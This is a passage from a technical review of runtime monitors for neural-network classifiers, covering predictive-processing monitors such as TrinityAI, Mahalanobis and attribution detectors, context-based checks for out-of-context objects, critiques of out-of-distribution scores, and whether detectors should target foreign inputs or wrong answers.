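The detectors in the previous section compare an input with the training data. An elephant in a living room may pass that comparison, because elephants and living rooms are both familiar and only the combination is unusual. A detector can detect the combination only if it predicts what belongs in a living room.

Predictive processing is a theory from cognitive science that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its model of the world when a prediction fails. Researchers at SRI International used this theory to design a system for monitoring neural networks, called Trinity and later TrinityAI. A model separate from the classifier predicts the input from its context. Surprise is the mismatch between this prediction and the observed input, and when it is large, the system should not trust the classifier.

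### The lane-marking example

*Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) explains the idea with a self-driving car that has to find the lane markings on a road. A conventional program searches every camera frame from scratch for roughly straight painted lines. This wastes computation, because the lanes have hardly moved since the previous frame, and it can fail where the paint is worn. The car can instead keep a model of the road, use it to predict where the lanes will appear in the next frame, and direct the vision program's search there. The vision program then reports only the prediction error, the difference between the predicted lanes and the lanes it found.

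The method resembles a Kalman filter, a standard way to track something by combining predictions with noisy measurements, each weighted by its expected accuracy. Suppose the model predicts that the left line is 1.80 metres from the car and the camera measures 1.90, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The difference between the two has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so a difference of 0.10 is normal, and the new estimate is the average, 1.85. If the camera instead measures 3.00 metres, perhaps because it has followed a seam in the asphalt, the difference is more than eight standard deviations. Averaging would then put the line at 2.40 metres, which is 0.60 metres from both the prediction and the measurement. The system should keep its prediction for the moment and look for the cause.

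Prediction also helps when an image has several possible explanations. If an object could be a bicycle or a pedestrian, the system can keep both hypotheses and favour the one that better predicts where the object goes next. Bicycles usually move with the traffic and pedestrians usually cross it.

### Model-centred assurance

An autonomous car uses perception to build a model of its surroundings, then uses the model to plan its actions. Jha, Rushby and Shankar argue that conventional software can check whether a plan is safe, provided the model is accurate, and that the effort to establish safety should therefore concentrate on the model. They require the model to be "safely approximate", meaning that any action that is safe in the model must also be safe in the world. The reverse need not hold, so the model may contain a hazard that does not exist.

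The system continuously checks this model against its prediction error. A small error leads to a small correction, but a large one may come from a faulty sensor, a misread image, a wrong model or a real change in the world, and a slower second level of the system identifies the cause. The system can ignore a mismatch between one sensor and the model for a few frames, but if many sensors don't match, the model is probably wrong. An overturned truck would cause surprise even if the object detector failed to recognise it, because the objects behind it would disappear from view.

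The paper's real-world example is an Uber test car that hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, the car's software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path, so it never correctly predicted where she was going. A system that treated each new label as evidence about an existing model would have been less likely to discard that history. This does not establish that predictive processing would have prevented the crash, and the paper contains no mathematics or case study.

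Jha, Rushby and Shankar also argue that the second level makes the model more cautious. This is true when it adds a "ghost" vehicle behind a truck that blocks the view. It is less clear in another of their examples, where a camera detects a bicycle on a motorway and the second level concludes that it must be a picture painted on a van, because the law bans bicycles there. If someone is cycling on the motorway, the model will contain a van that the system expects to keep up with the traffic instead of a slow, vulnerable cyclist.

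### Layer 1: features and attributions

*Runtime Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks Using Top-Down Context Models* (Roy, Cobb and colleagues, 2022) presents a monitor with two layers. Layer 1 is closer to the Mahalanobis detector than to the lane tracker. Its context consists of the classifier's label and the attributions that explain that label. Jha, Rushby and Shankar had earlier called Mahalanobis distances and attribution checks prudent, but said that they added little assurance and that changing a few pixels could often defeat such methods.

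For each class, Layer 1 fits two Gaussian distributions, one to the features of the training images and one to the integrated-gradient attributions of those features. It computes the Mahalanobis distance from each new input to both of the predicted class's distributions. Unlike Lee and colleagues' detector, it estimates a separate covariance matrix for each class.

The monitor flags the input if either distance is above the 95th percentile of its values on the training data. Each threshold alone flags 5% of the training images, so the two together flag

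$$0.05 + 0.05 - P(\text{both})$$

The monitor flags 5% of the training images if both thresholds flag the same images, and 10% if they never flag the same one. With 10,000 images, of which 500 exceed each threshold and 200 exceed both, it flags 800. These limits hold for new normal inputs only if their distances are distributed like those of the training images. The rate on new inputs may be higher, because the Gaussians fit the images used to estimate them better than they fit new ones.

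Using the 97.5th percentile on held-out normal images would keep the expected rate at about 5% or less. In *Towards Scalable, Trustworthy, and Collaborative AI*, Jha describes a more general method from the group's later work. It converts each score into a p-value using held-out normal data and combines the tests with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. He warns against just adding the scores. If foreign inputs raise one score by 1 on average and lower another by 1, the sum may have the same distribution as for normal inputs.

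The two distances in Layer 1 may also be identical. This happens if the features feed directly into the classifier's last layer and the attributions explain a logit, because each attribution is then the feature's difference from the baseline multiplied by a fixed weight. For example, a feature with a value of 7, a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 is two standard deviations from its mean. With a baseline of zero and a weight of 3, its attribution is 21, the mean attribution is 15 and the standard deviation is 3, so the attribution is also two standard deviations from its mean. The same holds for many features at once if none of the weights is zero. The attributions then add nothing, and the monitor flags exactly 5% of the training images. They could add something if they explained the softmax probability or used an earlier layer. Roy and colleagues do not specify which output they explain,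 and they report no results for Layer 1 without attributions.

### What Layer 1 detected

Each table cell gives the percentage of foreign images that the detector catches when it accepts 95% of normal ones, followed by the AUROC in percent.

| Network and training data | Foreign images | Softmax | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 44.69 / 97.31 | 63.57 / 93.53 | 72.89 / 91.53 | 83.68 / 93.15 |
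| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 42.06 / 90.8 | 79.48 / 96.25 | 94.26 / 97.41 | 94.58 / 97.14 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 45.46 / 90.10 | 57.14 / 89.30 | 85.86 / 97.21 | 86.86 / 94.47 |
| DenseNet, SVHN | ImageNet | 79.79 / 94.78 | 79.8 / 94.8 | 99.85 / 99.88 | 97.62 / 98.25 |
| DenseNet, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 69.31 / 91.9 | 69.3 / 91.9 | 97.03 / 98.92 | 93.54 / 96.68 |

In the first row, Layer 1 has by far the best catch rate, but softmax confidence has the highest AUROC. The catch rate and AUROC given for softmax cannot both be right. If softmax catches 44.69% of the foreign images, the other 55.31% score above the threshold, while 5% of the normal images score below it. Softmax then ranks at least $0.05 \times 0.5531$, or 2.77%, of the normal-foreign pairs in the wrong order, so its AUROC can't exceed 97.23%. The table also gives softmax a detection accuracy of 86.36%. If this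 is the best accuracy on an equal mix of normal and foreign images, as is usual, it limits the AUROC to about 96.3%. The AUROC is therefore more likely to be wrong than the catch rate.

Even without that number, the evidence for Layer 1 is mixed. It had the best catch rate on all three CIFAR-10 tests, but its lead over the Mahalanobis detector was about one point or less on two of them. On the network trained on SVHN, the Mahalanobis detector did better on both measures. Layer 1 never had the best AUROC. Roy and colleagues claim only that it is competitive with existing methods, which is fair for these tests. They did not test Layer 1 on adversarial inputs or on the harder pairing of CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100.

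### Layer 2: objects and their neighbours

Layer 2 checks whether the objects in a scene belong together. It treats the scene as a graph in which each object is a node. Two graph convolutional networks update each node by combining its data with those of its neighbours. RepG predicts an object's label from the appearance of the objects, while ConG predicts it from the labels, positions and sizes of the neighbouring objects. Training alternates between the two networks until their predictions agree.

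Computing the exact probability of a scene would require a sum over every possible way of labelling it. With ten objects and 80 classes, there are $80^{10}$, or about $10^{19}$, of these. Layer 2 therefore approximates the log-probability of the scene by a sum over the objects:

$$\sum_i \log p\big(y_i \mid y_{B(i)}, X\big)$$

Here $y_i$ is the label of object $i$, $y_{B(i)}$ are the labels of its neighbours and $X$ are the features of the objects. In a living room, the label "person" might have a probability of 0.5 and "elephant" 0.001. These give surprises of 0.7 and 6.9, so the elephant stands out.

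*Detecting out-of-context objects using contextual cues* (Acharya, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes the same networks with a slightly different score. The method classifies each object from its own pixels, then predicts its label again with the help of the context. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities. If the pixels give 0.9 for "elephant" and 0.1 for "sofa", while the context gives 0.05 and 0.95, the divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.05) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.95)$, or 2.38. If the context gave 0.8 and 0.2 instead, it would be 0.04.

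To test the method, Acharya and colleagues pasted objects into photographs from COCO, a public collection with 80 classes of everyday objects. In 72,137 images, the object does not belong in the scene, for example an animal indoors or an oven outdoors. In another 33,899, it is two to five times its normal size. The total is 106,036 images, although Roy and colleagues report 106,060. The networks were trained only on ordinary COCO photographs.

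On this dataset, the full method had an AUROC of 0.980, RepG alone 0.589 and softmax confidence 0.043. Softmax confidence was higher for the misplaced object than for an ordinary one in about 96% of pairs. It is still informative, because reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.957, close to that of the full method.

Acharya and colleagues say that softmax confidence is unreliable because the misplaced objects belong to familiar classes. That would explain an AUROC near 0.5, but not one near zero. The pasted objects may be unusually easy to recognise, because nothing in the photograph has to cover them and many are enlarged. Or someone may have reversed the sign of the score by mistake. Pasting objects into scenes where they belong would help separate the effect of context from that of pasting.

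The 0.980 result also depends on giving the monitor the correct position and label of every object. The next table shows results without this information. OCD is a separate set of 11,155 computer-generated indoor scenes.

| Method | COCO scenes | OCD |
|---|---|---|
| Correct positions and labels | 0.980 | 0.709 |
| Correct positions, predicted labels | 0.897 | 0.587 |
| Predicted positions and labels | 0.771 | – |
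| Softmax confidence | 0.043 | 0.402 |
| Softmax confidence, reversed | 0.957 | 0.598 |

A deployed monitor has to detect the objects itself, so 0.771 is the relevant figure for the COCO scenes. On OCD, reversed softmax did slightly better than the graph networks with predicted labels.

Layer 2 should flag the elephant in the living room even when the classifier correctly labels it an elephant. How useful this flag is depends on how much unusual surroundings increase the risk of error. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured this in five families of current vision models. The models scored 5 to 11 percentage points lower on objects shown alongside unusual objects than on the same kinds of objects shown alongside typical ones. The gap was smaller in larger models but did not disappear, and more training data did not narrow it. An unusual combination of objects is therefore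 a real warning sign, but a weak one by itself.

### Misperception without surprise

A monitor of this kind can fail when the same error affects both the prediction and the observation. Jha, Rushby and Shankar imagine a car whose perception system cannot detect red cars. Its model contains no red cars and predicts none, and none are detected in the next frame, so the monitor finds no discrepancy until the car hits a red one.

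The same can happen with the lane markings. If the camera shifts everything three metres to the left, the model learns to predict that the line is 4.80 metres away, and the camera measures 4.90. The prediction error is still 0.10 metres. Prediction error measures whether the model and the sensors agree, so it doesn't reveal a constant sensor error that the model has learned.

Jha, Rushby and Shankar reply that developers must remove such faults before the car goes into use. They suggest driving a few million miles in simulation and comparing the model that the car builds with the simulated world. This would reveal blindness to red cars if the simulation includes realistic enough ones, but not blindness to something that nobody thought to include. A second type of sensor also helps, since radar could detect a car that the camera misses. The 2022 monitor lacks this protection because both of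 its layers work from the same image.

Another version of the problem can affect Layer 2. Gairola and colleagues found that vision models rely on the objects that usually appear with an object to recognise it. If a detector mislabels the elephant in the living room as a sofa for this reason, the labels describe a normal room, and checking them against one another finds nothing wrong. Only a check that also uses the object's appearance can reveal the mistake. This may partly explain why the AUROC fell when the monitor had to use predicted labels.

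In *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture*, Salay and Czarnecki (2022) independently propose a design with a similar gap. It uses slow reasoning when a fast classifier has low confidence. If the classifier gives a person pushing a bicycle a probability of 0.55 for "cyclist", 0.40 for "pedestrian" and 0.05 for "car", the system can choose an action that is safe for both cyclists and pedestrians. If the probabilities are calibrated, one of those two labels is right 95% of the time. But a confident mistake does not trigger the slow reasoning, and Salay and Czarnecki acknowledge that some false detections would go uncaught because there is no suitable alternative class.

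### From graph networks to foundation models

The group's later work replaces the trained graph networks with large general-purpose models. Roy, Cobb and colleagues (2025) argue in *Zero-Shot Detection of Out-of-Context Objects using Foundation Models* that a model trained on one dataset may not learn what people consider normal. They use GPT-4 to judge what belongs in a scene, BLIP-2 to describe images in words and Stable Diffusion to repaint parts of them, all without training on the task. In *Semantic Verification of Foundation Models*, Jha compares the accuracy of this method with that of the graph networks and a vision-language model, which takes both images and text.

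| Dataset | Vision-language model | Graph networks | 2025 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-OOC | 23.45% | 73.29% | 90.82% |
| COCO scenes | 26.78% | 84.85% | 87.26% |

The improvement is large on MIT-OOC but only 2.4 points on the group's own COCO scenes. Jha lists quantitative, spatial and temporal reasoning as weaknesses of the approach. These weaknesses matter for a monitor that must notice an object of the wrong size or follow a lane from one frame to the next. In a separate test on road scenes, the group asked eight vision-language models about spatial relationships, such as whether a car was within 25 metres. The models did poorly until the group trained them further on the task.

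Jha also reports that context helps with partly hidden objects. When half of each object was covered, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 88.65% to 79.17%, while TrinityAI's fell from 95.51% to 93.13%. Accuracy fell much more for bicycles, which made up 1% of the objects. TrinityAI's accuracy on them fell from 66.25% to 31.36%, and the ordinary network's from 57.24% to 2.36%. These figures measure how accurately objects were labeled and don't show how well TrinityAI detects wrong labels.

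Other researchers have used context to check single objects. *Zero-Shot Object-Level Out-of-Distribution Detection with Context-Aware Inpainting* (Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents RONIN, which uses an image generator to repaint each detected object according to its predicted label. If a detector has labelled a fox "dog", the generator paints a dog in its place, and the difference from the original is evidence against the label. This method predicts pixels from context, but generating images is slow. *SAM3-O2D2* (2026) instead gives the class names to SAM3, a model that finds objects from a text description, and reports better detection than earlier methods that need no training, with less computation than image generation.

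SRI's successor to TrinityAI, called SANSHA, is a group of models that exchange conclusions and check them for consistency. Jha describes a possible failure. One model describes a person in military clothing as ready to take a shot, meaning a photograph. Another gives only 30% confidence that the person is holding a gun. A third combines these outputs, but interprets "shot" as gunfire, drops the uncertainty about the gun and classifies the person as a threat. The outputs appear to agree, so a check for disagreement would miss the mistake unless it also compared the meaning of "shot" and the confidence levels across outputs.

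## Does a low score mean that the input is foreign?

Benchmarks measure how well a detector's score separates one dataset from another. Li and colleagues object that scores computed from a classifier don't measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. Output scores such as softmax confidence measure how uncertain the network is about which known label to give, and feature distances measure how unusual the input's features are. An input from a different distribution can still get a confident label and produce ordinary features. Li and colleagues argue that a better scoring formula cannot fix this, because the network may never have learned what distinguishes its known classes from everything else.

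### Foreign inputs with familiar features

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and then tested it on dogs. The network was 95% accurate on its own classes, but its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The network only needed features that dogs share to tell cats from airplanes and trucks.

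Output scores can fail in the same way. A small network trained on automobiles and trucks labelled many dogs "truck", with about the same spread of confidence as for real trucks, so a threshold low enough to accept the trucks would also accept the dogs.

A network with two or three classes needs few features, so these are extreme cases. Li and colleagues also tested four networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. For each foreign dataset, they trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate normal features from foreign ones. The oracle made errors on the harder datasets, although it had trained on foreign examples that a real detector would not have. Even with the features of a very large transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was more than five points below perfect on ImageNet-OOD, a set of ImageNet-like photographs of new classes.

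They call the remaining error irreducible for any method based on features, but a linear oracle cannot establish that. Suppose normal inputs have values near 0 on a single feature, and foreign inputs have values near −10 or 10 in equal numbers. A linear score ranks half of the foreign inputs correctly and half wrongly, so its AUROC is 0.5, while the distance from 0 separates normal from foreign inputs perfectly. The Mahalanobis distance is also nonlinear, so in principle it could beat the oracle. The oracle also used only the features that enter the last layer, and earlier layers may hold information that these features lack.

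Another experiment gives stronger evidence that it is hard to choose which features a detector should use. When Li and colleagues kept only the feature directions that best revealed a particular foreign dataset, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten points on average. But the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on iNaturalist, a set of photographs of plants and animals. A developer who doesn't know what foreign inputs will arrive therefore can't choose the best directions in advance.

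### Uncertain labels on normal inputs

A photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a mouse and a screen, which are all ImageNet classes. The network can reasonably spread its probability over several labels, even though the photograph is normal. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find ImageNet images that fit more than one label. Output scores separated these images from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

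The opposite error occurs with striped patterns, one of the classes in the Textures dataset. ImageNet has no such class, but the networks labelled these images about as confidently as normal ones, and every output score distinguished the two about as well as chance would.

Across 14 networks and three foreign datasets, softmax confidence had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, so about two thirds of the foreign images passed when the detector accepted 95% of the normal ones. The largest logit, the energy score and the entropy of the softmax output also had average FPR95s above 60%. The networks included several large pretrained models, so the weakness isn't limited to small or old classifiers.

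The same happens with text. BART, a language model, was 96.3% accurate at deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When thresholds on its output scores were set to accept 95% of its usual sentence pairs, they also accepted at least 95% of pairs from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions. For QNLI, a set of questions and answers from Wikipedia, the paper reports an acceptance rate of more than 92% in its text but 83% to 88% in its table.

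The SNLI result also poses a difficulty for the argument. SNLI uses the same three labels as BART's training data, so BART may label many of these pairs correctly. Accepting the correctly labelled pairs is a mistake if the aim is to find foreign inputs, but not if it is to find wrong answers.

Similarly, a language model's answers can agree with each other and still be wrong. If a model has learned a false date and gives it every time someone asks, a test that samples 20 answers will find perfect agreement.

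### Why the usual remedies do not close the gap

Ensembles seem to offer a way out, because networks that agree on familiar inputs may disagree on foreign ones. If $\bar p$ is the average of the outputs $p_1, \dots, p_M$ of $M$ networks and $H$ is entropy, the total uncertainty splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + I$$

The sum measures how unsure the individual networks are, or aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder $I$ measures their disagreement, or epistemic uncertainty. Suppose there are two networks and two classes. If both networks give probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, the total is 0.69 and $I$ is 0. If one gives 1 and 0 and the other gives 0 and 1, the total is again 0.69, but $I$ is also 0.69.

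Li and colleagues reply that disagreement shrinks as training data accumulates. With unlimited data, only one set of weights remains plausible, so $I$ falls to zero for every input, including foreign ones. They tested this using an approximate distribution over the weights of a last layer that distinguished airplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training data, detection performance got worse and approached that of a single network.

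This argument is convincing for a last layer with few weights. In a deep network, many settings of the weights may agree on all normal inputs but disagree elsewhere, and more normal data may not remove that disagreement. So ensembles may still help detect foreign inputs, but their members are not guaranteed to disagree on any particular one. For example, several networks trained on airplanes, cats and trucks could all label a dog "cat".

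Training on foreign examples leaves gaps too. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards, porcupines and a third class for everything else, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the third class. It put bottles and cans in the third class but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. They also trained a CIFAR-10 network to be uncertain about a collection of outliers. This improved detection on most sets of new classes but reduced accuracy by more than ten percentage points on known classes in changed conditions.

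Generative models don't solve the problem either, because whether an input is more likely to be foreign depends on the ratio

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{foreign})}{p(x)}$$

and a model of the training data supplies only the denominator. In an example from Li and colleagues, normal values have a mean of 0, foreign values have a mean of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A model that fits the normal values perfectly gives an AUROC of 0.86. If someone moves its centre to −3, where it fits them badly, the AUROC rises to 0.92. That does not make a bad model better in general, because if the foreign values had a mean of −2 instead, the perfect model would still give 0.86 and the displaced one only 0.08. The example shows that the best score depends on where the foreign inputs lie.

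The level of detail a model captures matters too. Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of cats and dogs, spread evenly over 10 breeds of cat and 1,000 breeds of dog. A model that captures the frequency of each breed makes any dog 100 times less probable than any cat, and this difference is useless for detecting other animals. Typicality, the alternative to likelihood, also depends on which property is measured. A plain grey image is highly atypical in its distance from the centre of the distribution, but typical in its average pixel value.

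Li and colleagues found the same conflict in real models. When they made the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis distance fit normal ImageNet features less well, it detected ImageNet-OOD better. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet did badly at detecting textures as out-of-distribution. It could often reconstruct them accurately from noisy copies, although it had never trained on them.

### A foreign input with perfect conformance

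Li and colleagues do not test sampling, but their argument also applies to it. Suppose every input has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Cats are centred on (2, 0) and dogs on (−2, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in each feature. The best classifier labels an input "cat" when $x_1$ is positive and does not use $x_2$, because $x_2$ has the same distribution for cats and dogs.

A detector adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to both features. The conformance of an input labelled "cat" is then $\Phi(x_1/0.5)$. The table compares a normal input with a foreign one.

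| Input | Squared distance to the cat mean | Softmax confidence | Conformance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, (0.2, 0) | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Foreign, (5, 30) | 909 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The softmax confidence here, $1/(1+e^{-4x_1})$, is the true probability of "cat" for inputs from the two classes. The normal input is a slightly unusual cat, 1.8 standard deviations from the mean. The foreign input is 30 standard deviations away in the second feature, but none of its noisy copies will cross the boundary in any feasible number of samples. Any conformance threshold that accepts the normal input also accepts the foreign one.

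Taking more samples makes the estimates more precise but doesn't change the order. A worst-case search such as PRO also fails if its steps are small, because the boundary is 5 units away. ABC would never change the second feature, because its attribution is zero, so the score is the same for (5, 30) as for (5, 0). The Mahalanobis distance reveals the foreign input only if the features it uses still contain $x_2$. If the network has discarded $x_2$ before its last layer, as happened with the dogs, the distance at that layer can't reveal the input.

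Sampling detects a foreign input if the input happens to lie near a decision boundary. PRO's results on CIFAR-10 suggest that foreign inputs often do, although PRO's advantage faded on ImageNet. Hein and colleagues' theorem shows that ReLU networks normally have stable regions far from the data, and the safety-case templates had already warned that ABC might miss inputs in such regions.

### Different outliers need different tests

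Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment close to this example in *Are all outliers alike?*. They trained a classifier on points in two interlocking half-moons, one for each class, and added three clusters of foreign points. One cluster was far from all the training data, another was within the data's overall spread but away from both classes, and the third was near the boundary between the classes. The table gives the share of all foreign points that each test flagged when it accepted 95% of the normal ones.

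| Test | Foreign points flagged | Clusters it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance to the training data as a whole | 39.09% | Away from both classes; near the boundary |
| Softmax confidence | 60.91% | Far from all data |
| Reconstruction from each class's main directions of variation | 80.91% | Near the boundary |
| Disagreement among the labels of the nearest training points | 15% | Far from all data; away from both classes |

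The last test resembles conformance, but it counts the labels of nearby training points rather than those of altered copies. The nearest neighbours of a foreign point beyond one of the half-moons all belong to the same class, so their labels fully agree.

The tests complement one another. Label disagreement alone flagged 15% of foreign points. Adding the Mahalanobis distance raised the share to 54.09%, adding the reconstruction error as well raised it to 95.91%, and adding softmax confidence raised it to 99.55%. Existing detectors look either for inputs far from the training data or for inputs with uncertain labels. Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting OODs as datapoints with High Uncertainty*, propose looking for both.

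On real images, the combination helped less consistently. With a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, Kaur and colleagues flagged 85.90% of SVHN images, 13 points more than a tuned Mahalanobis detector, but the gain on Tiny ImageNet was less than one point. With a DenseNet trained on SVHN, the combination flagged 98.02% of ImageNet images, slightly fewer than the Mahalanobis detector. They fitted the combination's weights on normal images and copies altered by a gradient-sign attack, so they needed no examples from the foreign datasets.

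Li and colleagues are more sceptical of combinations. They added normalised Mahalanobis and softmax scores together, which improved detection on textures for some networks but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. The half-moon experiment explains both results. Combining tests works if each foreign input is unusual in at least one way that the network's features preserve. It can't recover a difference that the features have lost, or distinguish a foreign point near the boundary from a normal point in the same place. The latter problem arises with the ImageNet images that fit several labels.

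### Catching wrong answers instead

Jaeger and colleagues would judge a detector by whether it catches wrong answers, and Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, take the same view. If $f(x)$ is the network's answer and $\Omega(x)$ the correct one, the network's scope is

$$\mathcal D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

and a perfect detector rejects everything outside it. A good OOD detector can do badly by this standard. In one of their examples, a CIFAR-10 network is 93.7% accurate on ordinary test images and 80.4% accurate on images brightened by a factor of two. Take 10,000 of each, and suppose a perfect OOD detector counts the brightened images as foreign. It accepts the 630 ordinary images with wrong labels and rejects 8,040 brightened ones with right labels.

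When foreign inputs belong to new classes, a detector is right to reject them all, but it still lets through the network's errors on ordinary images. Guérin and colleagues tested six detectors in 54 settings that included new classes, changed conditions and attacks. They report that very good OOD detection results can give a false impression of safety, and that ranking detectors by these results does not identify the one that best catches errors.

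This aim answers part of Li and colleagues' objection. The normal cat at (0.2, 0) has a 31% chance of being a dog, so a low score is a useful warning even though the input is not foreign. The same is true of some images with several plausible labels. Jha and colleagues also intended ABC to indicate accuracy, and its average score fell with accuracy on rotated digits.

If the aim is to catch errors rather than foreign inputs, false alarms on difficult normal inputs are more acceptable, but the confident score of 1 at (5, 30) is still a problem. If that input belongs to a new class, the network cannot label it correctly, so the detector has missed an error as well as a foreign input.

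Jaeger and colleagues' experiments show how much the ranking depends on the aim. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve (the average error rate among accepted inputs, so lower is better), in percent, for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100.

| Test inputs | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Unfamiliar kinds of known classes | 7.0 | 15.8 |
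| Corrupted images | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8 | 21.9 |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 25.5 | 22.2 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 45.6 | 47.0 |

The Mahalanobis distance was better on two of the three sets of new classes and worse on everything else. Across all the datasets tested, which included wildlife photographs and tissue samples, softmax confidence was the best or nearly the best score except on new classes. In some cases it did this well only when averaged over repeated runs with randomly disabled units.

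Earlier comparisons may have underrated softmax confidence because of a rounding error. In 32-bit arithmetic, a logit that leads all the others by 18 or by 25 gives a confidence of exactly 1, so the score cannot rank the two inputs. On a transformer trained on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the AUROC for detecting wrong answers from 85.85% to 94.90%.

Results were similar for medical images. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found no advanced score that consistently beat softmax confidence. It also found that methods that had improved OOD detection did not necessarily catch more errors on familiar inputs. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) also concluded that OOD methods are poorly suited to detecting failures.

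Failure prediction, the rival aim, is also ambiguous. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) defines it as finding errors on in-distribution inputs only, whereas *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) counts every wrong prediction, wherever the input came from. A heavily corrupted image may have no agreed correct label. The results also depend on which unusual inputs the tester chooses to include.

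A right answer may not be enough in safety-critical uses either, because the network could be right by luck in conditions that nobody tested. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the aims as complementary in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. They distinguish three kinds of monitor for a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checks whether the aircraft is operating in the conditions the system was designed for, such as permitted weather. The second checks whether the image resembles the training data, and the third looks for signs that the network is failing.

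*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a different check, which discards a prediction if the features the network normally relies on are missing from its internal representation of the image. This could catch a confident answer based on something irrelevant, but it would not catch the dogs, whose features matched those of cats.

### One score for three kinds of bad input

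If a single score could catch foreign inputs, attacks and ordinary errors, the choice between aims would matter less. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, test this directly with a method called MACS. It checks whether a network's inner layers point toward the same answer, in the usual way, as its output:

1. Compress the input to each chosen layer into a short list of numbers, keeping the directions that most affect the layer's output.
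2. Group the lists from the training images into clusters, and record how often each class occurs in each cluster.
3. For a new input, use its cluster memberships to estimate the probability of every class at every layer.
4. Compare the resulting table of probabilities with the average table for confident, correctly labelled training images of the predicted class. The score is the cosine similarity between the two.

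Suppose one cluster at some layer is 80% cats and another is 10% cats. An input that belongs 75% to the first and 25% to the second gets a cat probability of $0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.1$, or 0.625, at that layer. If most cats get a probability near 0.6 there, the input's 0.625 supports the label "cat".

Capelli and colleagues set one threshold for all kinds of bad input, so that the detector accepts 95% of correctly labelled normal images. This is a realistic test, since a user doesn't know in advance what will go wrong. For a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, the table gives the percentage of bad inputs that still pass.

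| Bad inputs | MACS | Softmax | Feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal images with wrong labels | 55 | 57 | 75 |
| Corrupted images, mildest level | 81 | 84 | 88 |
| Corrupted images, strongest level | 57 | 65 | 73 |
| SVHN | 34 | 34 | 20 |
| Scenes (Places365) | 40 | 49 | 51 |
| Basic iterative method | 51 | 69 | 37 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 30 | 30 | 16 |
| DeepFool | 23 | 30 | 43 |
| PGD | 53 | 71 | 48 |
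| Mean | 53 | 60 | 57 |

The mean covers all five levels of corruption, the two foreign datasets and the four attacks, but not the ordinary errors. MACS had the best mean, but it still let through more than half of the bad inputs. On VGG16, an older convolutional network, MACS and feature squeezing tied at 60%, and softmax was at 63%.

For ordinary errors, softmax confidence separated right from wrong answers better than MACS, with an AUROC of 0.90 against 0.87 on the transformer and 0.87 against 0.83 on VGG16, though MACS accepted slightly fewer errors at the chosen threshold. MACS had its clearest advantage on the basic iterative method and PGD, two attacks that produce confident wrong labels. On VGG16, softmax did no better than chance against them, while MACS reached 0.78 and 0.79.

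The means also mix the two aims. Capelli and colleagues apparently count every corrupted image as bad, even those the network still labels correctly. Mild corruption may leave many labels correct, so accepting 81% of these images could be partly right. The ranking changes without the corrupted images. Across the two foreign datasets and four attacks, the average share that passes on the transformer is 36% for feature squeezing, 39% for MACS and 47% for softmax. On VGG16 it is 43% for feature squeezing and 54% for the other two.

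However, MACS adds only about one to three times the network's own running time, while this version of feature squeezing, which includes a slow smoothing filter, adds 180 to 290 times.

### What would settle the matter

A test could count both kinds of mistake on the same mixed stream of inputs: wrong labels that the detector accepts and right labels that it rejects. Suppose a stream of 1,000 inputs has this composition:

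| Inputs | Right labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 760 | 40 |
| Known classes in changed conditions | 105 | 45 |
| New classes | 0 | 50 |

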